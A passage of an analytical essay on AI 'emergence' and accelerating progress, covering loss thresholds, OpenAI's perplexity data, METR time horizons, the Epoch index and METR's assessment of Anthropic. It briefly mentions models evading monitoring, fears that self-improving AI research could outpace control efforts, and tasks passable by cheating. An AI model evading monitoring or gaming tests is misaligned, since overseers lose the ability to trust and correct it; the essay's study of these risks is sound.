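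Their next premise is that a system's complexity can come from how its parts interact or from what was put into it. Water molecules are simple and alike, so any complicated pattern in their flow comes from how they interact. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each parameter individually to fit text that people wrote, and that text already contains arithmetic, translation and reasoning. A model's complicated behavior may only reflect complicated input, so behavior alone can't show that anything emerged.

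Krakauer and colleagues would not call an improvement emergent just because the score jumps suddenly. A computer program may fail completely until someone adds its last loop and then work perfectly, but they would not call that emergence. They also doubt the comparison between such jumps and melting ice, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" refers to billions of interacting parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

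They conclude that the evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers would need to find a small number of internal variables that the model uses, and show that these predict its behavior without reference to individual parameters. Two models might both add three-digit numbers perfectly, one by using thousands of separate rules for particular combinations of digits and the other by adding column by column and carrying. Their scores would be identical, but only the column method has a short description. From that description, researchers could also predict that the model will be able to add ten-digit numbers, which the other model would probably get wrong.

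Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- Adding more components produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly into a state that needs a new description.
- The model compresses information internally and uses the compressed form.
- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent much else.
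- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

One of Krakauer and colleagues' main examples is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence without an increase in scale. But they say there is only weak evidence that the network relies on this representation, and they cite a study that found a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model of the game.

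The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle seems a stronger case of emergence than GPT-3's addition. A short formula with five frequencies describes the network's method and predicts its answers. Nobody has found an equally compact description of how GPT-3 added. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for emergence in large language models in general provocative but incomplete.

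Rogers and Luccioni also consider the philosophical meaning of emergence, in which a whole behaves unlike its parts, as a tornado behaves unlike the dust and debris it consists of. They accept that language models are emergent in a similar sense, because researchers can't yet explain what a model knows from its parameters. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a reason not to call the models emergent. Rogers and Luccioni see nothing special about language models, however, because the same is true of a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

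The Santa Fe definition is hard to apply to language models because it depends on an ability's origin as well as on whether the system has a short description. A pocket calculator can be described briefly without mentioning its transistors, but Krakauer and colleagues don't call its functions emergent, because engineers designed them. A language model's developers chose next-token prediction as the goal and may never have thought about addition, so it is hard to judge whether its ability to add counts as designed.

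### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A model has an emergent capability if it succeeds at a task by using a compact internal description. It has emergent intelligence if it uses such descriptions across a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator contains efficient methods for many problems but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose, so it is capable but not intelligent.

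Krakauer and colleagues include economy of effort in their definition of intelligence. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, with different pairings in different contexts. Both species could learn by trial and error to infer which context applied, and a similar pattern of activity formed in the hippocampus of each, a part of the brain involved in memory. But people could form that pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown this effect of instruction in a language model.

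Language models change their behavior after a short instruction. But to meet this standard, the instruction would have to create a new internal structure, and it might only select one that the model already has. The 2026 results in mathematics are harder to dismiss as the work of a better calculator. The model that extended what mathematicians knew about the zeta function combined two existing methods, which is much closer to what Krakauer and colleagues admire in a mathematician. It is unknown whether the model did this efficiently or with a compact internal description.

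News coverage can easily blur the distinction between intelligence and capabilities. TechTalks ran a 2025 article under the headline *Are LLMs truly intelligent?*, although most of the paper it reported on is about the narrower question of capabilities.

The strongest reply to Krakauer and colleagues is that a sudden, useful ability matters whatever happens inside the model. If a new model can break into bank computers and the previous one couldn't, banks need better defenses whether the new model has a compact theory of software or many special rules. Wei says emergent abilities deserve attention because researchers can't easily predict them from scaling curves, the trainer didn't specify them, and nobody has tested every possible task. None of these reasons depends on the model's internal organization. Krakauer and colleagues also admit they have no theory of which tasks require a network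 to reorganize and which only require a larger one, so nobody can yet use their definition to predict new abilities.

This is a good reason to track abilities closely, but a weaker reason to borrow a term from physics. Rogers and Luccioni note that simple networks show the same jumps under all-or-nothing scoring, so the jumps may not be special to language models. Evidence about a model's internal workings is also useful in practice, because knowing how a model adds might show whether it will fail on ten-digit sums, which a test on three-digit sums can't show.

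### What people used the word to argue

According to CSET, members of Congress, journalists and researchers have all discussed "emergent capabilities", often without being clear about what the term meant. In the abstract of her 2023 talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers describes a popular account in which such properties may threaten humanity's existence.

Others used the case against emergence to reassure people. Stanford HAI's announcement of the "mirage" paper included the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", where artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of what people can. The paper's re-scoring doesn't support so broad a claim, because it smoothed the curves for known tasks using results that already existed. Quanta Magazine was more careful, saying that abilities develop gradually and predictably "depending on how you measure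 them".

Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that developers can predict a larger model's loss but not its particular abilities or outputs. The predictable improvement and the appearance of useful abilities encourage companies to build larger models quickly, but the unpredictability makes it hard to foresee what will happen when people use them. A developer can therefore justify an expensive training run without knowing what the finished model will do, which is a strong argument for testing it before release.

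This argument requires only that nobody has predicted the abilities, so it holds even if they appear gradually and have some basis in the training data. Forecasting has improved since 2022, but the most successful long-range method needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so researchers can't use it to predict an ability that nobody thought to test for.

Critics worry that the word makes the results of engineering look spontaneous. The claim on *60 Minutes* that a Google system had adapted to Bengali without being trained on it drew attention away from the Bengali in its training data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that talk of emergence also adds to the impression that developers can't, or needn't, specify where a model is safe to use. Companies may then release a model without good evidence that it works in all the settings where it's used, or for speakers of languages that are rare in its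 training data.

Ganguli and colleagues' case for testing is compatible with this criticism. A developer may be surprised that its model can write working attacks on software, but the developer chose the training text, decided which answers to reward and released the model. It could also have searched the text for similar attacks and tested for the ability before release.

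## Abilities plotted against next-token error: the case for thresholds

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing larger models with smaller ones, but size is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on more and better-filtered text, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Some researchers compare models by loss, the average error of their next-token predictions, because loss reflects training as well as size.

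### Models with the same loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models had the same design, method of dividing text into tokens and mix of training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, six in each language, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and math word problems.

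Du and colleagues trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its score against its loss. On each benchmark, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model scored about the same as a larger one that had reached the same loss with less training. Another 28 models, trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on the same curves. Meta's published results for four sizes of LLaMA did too, except those for the largest model early in its training.

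These were base models, tested only with prompts. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with equal loss performed differently after fine-tuning, and others in which the relationship between loss and performance did not hold when the training text changed. The fine-tuning exception is important in practice because companies train nearly every model they release well beyond the base stage.

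### Where scores leave chance

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. They write η for the loss at which scores begin to rise. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N according to

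L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ and α are positive constants and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Scores leave chance when L falls to η, which happens at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss thus produces a threshold in size, but that size isn't fixed, because more training text lets a smaller model reach the same loss. This may partly explain why PaLM showed some abilities at smaller sizes than LaMDA or GPT-3. Comparing their published losses can't test this explanation, because the three model families trained on different text and split it into different tokens.

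The scoring rule doesn't explain the threshold on the exam questions. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only toward 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The models had learned not to favor any option, which is the best strategy for someone who knows nothing about the question. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models scoring near zero on GSM8K could solve some problems when shown part of the solution, so the flat stretch may come partly from the test's difficulty.

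Only the three long training runs show the threshold, because the other 28 models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. At the threshold, the performance curve bends rather than jumps. This supports the claim that an ability emerges only once loss falls below a certain level, but not the claim that it appears abruptly.

Equal loss also need not mean equal ability. Loss is an average over every token, so a model could learn to do algebra with little change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of algebra, and that a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

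### The thresholds in OpenAI's data

In November 2026, Pachocki made a similar argument about the most advanced models and supported it by publishing internal measurements of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same held-out text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do.

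杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associated with each level.

| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving long-standing open problems one after another |
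| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

These numbers can't be compared directly with Du and colleagues' 2.2, which comes from different text and different tokens. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual for loss, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7, and a model at 0.76 has a perplexity of about 2.1. With base-2 logarithms, they would be about 2.0 and 1.7.

Either change is small for a single token, but the gains multiply over a passage. If error is measured in natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 20-token line about 20 times as probable, since e^(0.15 × 20) ≈ 20.

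OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki's account in 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack channels when the loss reached about 0.76. This felt almost surreal to staff who had once been mathematicians.

Pachocki thinks research on training methods could see a similar "avalanche" as soon as 2027. AI systems have already begun to contribute. One researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another said an idea worked only after Codex suggested a change. Better training methods would produce models that find still better methods, and Pachocki doubts that efforts to control and monitor AI could keep up. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and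 not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

Pachocki's first four levels describe abilities that OpenAI had already seen. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where each ability would fall on the scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him.

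His objection is strong. Once we know which model first showed an ability, we can always look up that model's loss, just as we could look up its release date or training cost. Any quantity that changed steadily over the same years would give an equally neat list. The match with loss would be stronger evidence if an ability had failed to appear in a model that was newer and more expensive than its predecessors but had a higher loss.

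The levels are also approximate. Chain-of-thought prompting was already helping PaLM and GPT-3 in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so 0.91 can at most mark the point where it became reliable. At the lower levels, the effect of loss is hard to separate from that of other changes. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) recalls OpenAI's Greg Brockman describing a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI's latest models differ from earlier ones in many ways besides loss, any of which could have contributed to the mathematics.

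### Improvements that loss misses

The next-token loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, a period in which reasoning models arrived. OpenAI measures the loss on the base model, so what a model later learns through reinforcement learning can't affect the number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection first when he replied to Pachocki in December. He compared loss with a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability that researchers estimate from its scores on many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

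| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 did far better in the AIME mathematics contest. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet the index rose from 130 to 140.

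Pachocki might answer that reinforcement learning (RL) only draws out what the base model already contains. When Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, base models eventually solved most of the problems that their RL-trained versions could, which partly supports this view. On this view, a low enough loss is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. OpenAI could have turned GPT-4's base model into a reasoning model, but not one that proves open conjectures.

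Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of recent progress loss leaves out. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

index = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

where the index is Epoch AI's and the fit chooses a, b and c. The date stands in for everything that improved apart from the base model's predictions. At constant log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

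If it does, Pachocki's thresholds will change over time. An ability that first appeared at a loss of 0.76 in 2026 might appear at 0.80 a year later because developers had got better at training models after the base stage.

Loss can also fall sharply without a matching rise in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss fell about seven times as fast from early 2026 as before, while two broad capability measures kept to their earlier trends. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

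### What else can change the number

OpenAI changed its tokens during the period the figures cover. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 95, their average losses per token are 0.91 and 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some improvement.

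The choice of text also matters. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. He points out that developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the curve but accepts that it could, and notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text. All 13 models were tested on the same passages, which should cancel some of the random error, but a small sample from one company's codebase may still not represent code in general, let alone other writing.

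Ivanov's data are somewhat reassuring. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and his result changed little whichever one he used. He also corrected for differences in tokens. But this shows only that code is a reasonable test for open models, while Ord's suspicion is about OpenAI's models.

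Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different datasets, loss doesn't correspond directly to any practical task, and chain-of-thought reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering the loss. He also says that nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go. Some of what programmers write, such as variable names, is unpredictable even in principle. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30. Near that minimum, a very small change in loss could therefore accompany a large gain in ability, and equal steps on Pachocki's scale needn't mean equal progress.

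A company that agreed to a limit could also make its model's loss look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

### Reasons to track loss anyway

Loss has a great advantage over benchmarks because models don't reach a perfect score and make it useless. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements that a count of training compute would miss, such as an algorithm that gets more out of the same number of operations.

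Many of the objections concern comparisons between companies, and they matter less if one developer measures its own successive models on the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this comparison should matter most to us at first. OpenAI's series of such measurements has already shown that pre-training was still producing better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare evidence from inside a secretive company.

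Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, and he published Anthropic's own curve. He doubts that loss should be the basis for a limit, because companies that could not lower it further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather track several measures together, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

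### What a forecast would look like

Pachocki predicts that the next set of abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and suspects that today's tests may not cover them. Almost any new ability at 0.69 would therefore seem to confirm this prediction. In his second prediction, about the avalanche in training research, he gives an ability and a year but no loss, and he says only what could happen.

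A proper forecast would name the ability and the loss before training began. OpenAI might predict that a model with a loss of 0.70 on its current test set will solve at least 40% of a fixed list of research problems, and that no model with a loss above 0.74 will solve more than 5%. It would also have to specify in advance the later training and the amount of computation per problem, since either could change the result. The forecast would fail if a model with a loss of 0.76 solved half of the list, or if one with a loss of 0.70 solved almost none.

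OpenAI could test the existing thresholds without waiting for a new model. It could take base models with losses of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.76, give them all its latest reinforcement learning, and set them the same open problems. If only the last one succeeded, that would be good evidence that loss itself matters. The company could also publish how many problems each model solved during the year or more that the company had been trying them. Slack messages can make a change feel sudden even when the solution rate had been rising slowly for months. A plot of that rate against loss would show whether it jumped at 0.76.

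## Trend measurements: whether progress is accelerating

Researchers track AI progress with several measures besides next-token loss, and many people who look at the graphs conclude that progress is accelerating. They may mean any of four things:

- Scores are rising.
- Scores are rising faster than before.
- New kinds of ability are appearing more often.
- New abilities are appearing more abruptly.

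AI can progress without accelerating, as when scores rise at a steady rate for years. Scores can also rise faster without new abilities emerging, because models are getting better at tasks they could already partly do. And if companies released larger models at longer intervals, new abilities might appear more abruptly even while overall progress slowed.

The best-known measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. This length grows exponentially, so it is easy to mistake rising scores for accelerating ones. If it doubles every 7 months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, since 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows 8-fold, since 2^(12/4) = 8. The table shows three hypothetical series of models that all start at one hour.

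| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months throughout | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 7 months in the first year, then 4 months | 3.3 hours | 26 hours | 210 hours |

If the doubling time is constant, the models gain more hours each year than the year before, so an ordinary graph curves upward. The growth rate is still constant, so the graph is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Progress accelerates on that scale only if the doubling time shortens, as in the last row.

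### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, the organization behind this measure, calls the length a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first works out how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly in software and machine learning. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which we can write as

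P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1 and H is four hours, the model will complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours, so it can't reliably do half a day's work. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, and the model may finish in minutes.

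### The seven-month trend and its revision

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It revised the test in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

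| Trend measured from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 197 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later, as it would be if progress were accelerating. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the later trends are based on fewer models. On the original tasks, the confidence interval for the trend since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlaps the interval for the whole period (162 to 223 days).

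The revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Such a change could make progress seem to speed up between two editions of the graph.

Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in those times. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Doubling every horizon, for example, leaves the ratio between one year and the next unchanged. The trend could still be biased if the people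 METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, because the error would then grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may also not make it harder for AI by equal amounts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

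A rough calculation suggests how this could distort the trend. On the revised tasks, METR put GPT-4o (May 2024) at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at about an hour, a doubling roughly every 80 days, mostly across the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling roughly every 110 days. Measured growth therefore slowed once models had passed the easy stretch, but the underlying improvement may not have slowed. The easy stretch can't explain why growth remained well above the long-run rate in 2025.

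Some people think the horizon is growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for this so far on METR's own measure. It finds more support when it compares models with people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects the recent pace to be temporary, because developers have been moving compute into reinforcement learning and can't keep increasing its share at the same rate once it takes up a sizable part of their spending.

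### Why METR's measure is becoming unreliable

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concludes that a trend forecast she made in mid-January was much too low. She had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

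The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether progress accelerated. Opus 4.6 would be hardly better than Opus 4.5 at the low end, while at the high end the time horizon would have doubled almost four times, or about every 20 days.

The interval is so wide because few of METR's tasks are too hard for the newest models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

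METR's test also has trouble with short-term comparisons in the middle of its range. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. If the test can't reliably separate those two models, it can't show whether progress sped up in a particular quarter.

The results of a small test also depend heavily on which tasks it includes. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours long in an earlier version of the test, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could have lengthened the model's horizon without improving its other research skills.

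On November 20, METR published an update with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence that scores are rising, but exponential growth at an unchanged rate does not mean that progress is accelerating.

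New tasks that are long or open-ended make measurement harder. Timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and a reliable average needs several people. A program often can't check the answer to an open-ended task. In one such task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon for such work would depend on the judges as well as the model.

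### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single benchmark can't show a long trend, because poor models all score near zero and very good ones all score near 100%. A benchmark separates only the models that score in between, and models now pass through that range too quickly for one benchmark to show whether progress is speeding up.

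The index links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch uses a formula of the following kind, which it also applied to individual math questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates models. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. In the made-up example below, a is 0.2 for both tests.

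| Model's ability (θ) | Easy test, difficulty 120 | Hard test, difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 2% |
| 140 | 98% | 12% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% |

Progress seems to have almost stopped on the easy test and to be speeding up on the hard one. On the index, each model scores 10 points higher than the last. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released a little over a year later.

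Late in 2025, Epoch found that the best scores on the index had begun to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly in April, using the index and three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on math benchmarks, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly.

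Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The results are good evidence that progress became faster after companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but they can't show whether it then continued at a new, steady rate or kept getting faster.

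WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

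Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on an index is as large as the step from 140 to 150. If the upper step is smaller, an apparent acceleration may not be real. Lewis says that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding might matter far more than all later improvements in the success rate.

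This is a serious difficulty for claims about AI capability in general. It matters less for narrower claims, such as that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans, used to double every 7 months and now doubles every 4. Hours are a real unit, even if each doubling isn't equally hard. An index has no such unit, which is a reason to be careful with the most widely reported finding of November 2026.

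### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That finding came from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

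METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers both released and unreleased models.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
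| Range across other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained nearly as much on the index in one year as they previously would have in two. A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The 95% interval assumes one method of analysis, so it understates the uncertainty. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

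METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. Other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

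Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

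Anthropic's own statements were close to METR's conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version that METR read, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and said it might plausibly have exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

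The size of the speed-up surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. News reports often left out METR's qualification about well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for instance, said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

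### Cotra's inference from the doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a much larger conclusion from the assessment, arguing that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that algorithms accounted for a share s of past progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

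1 + 1/s

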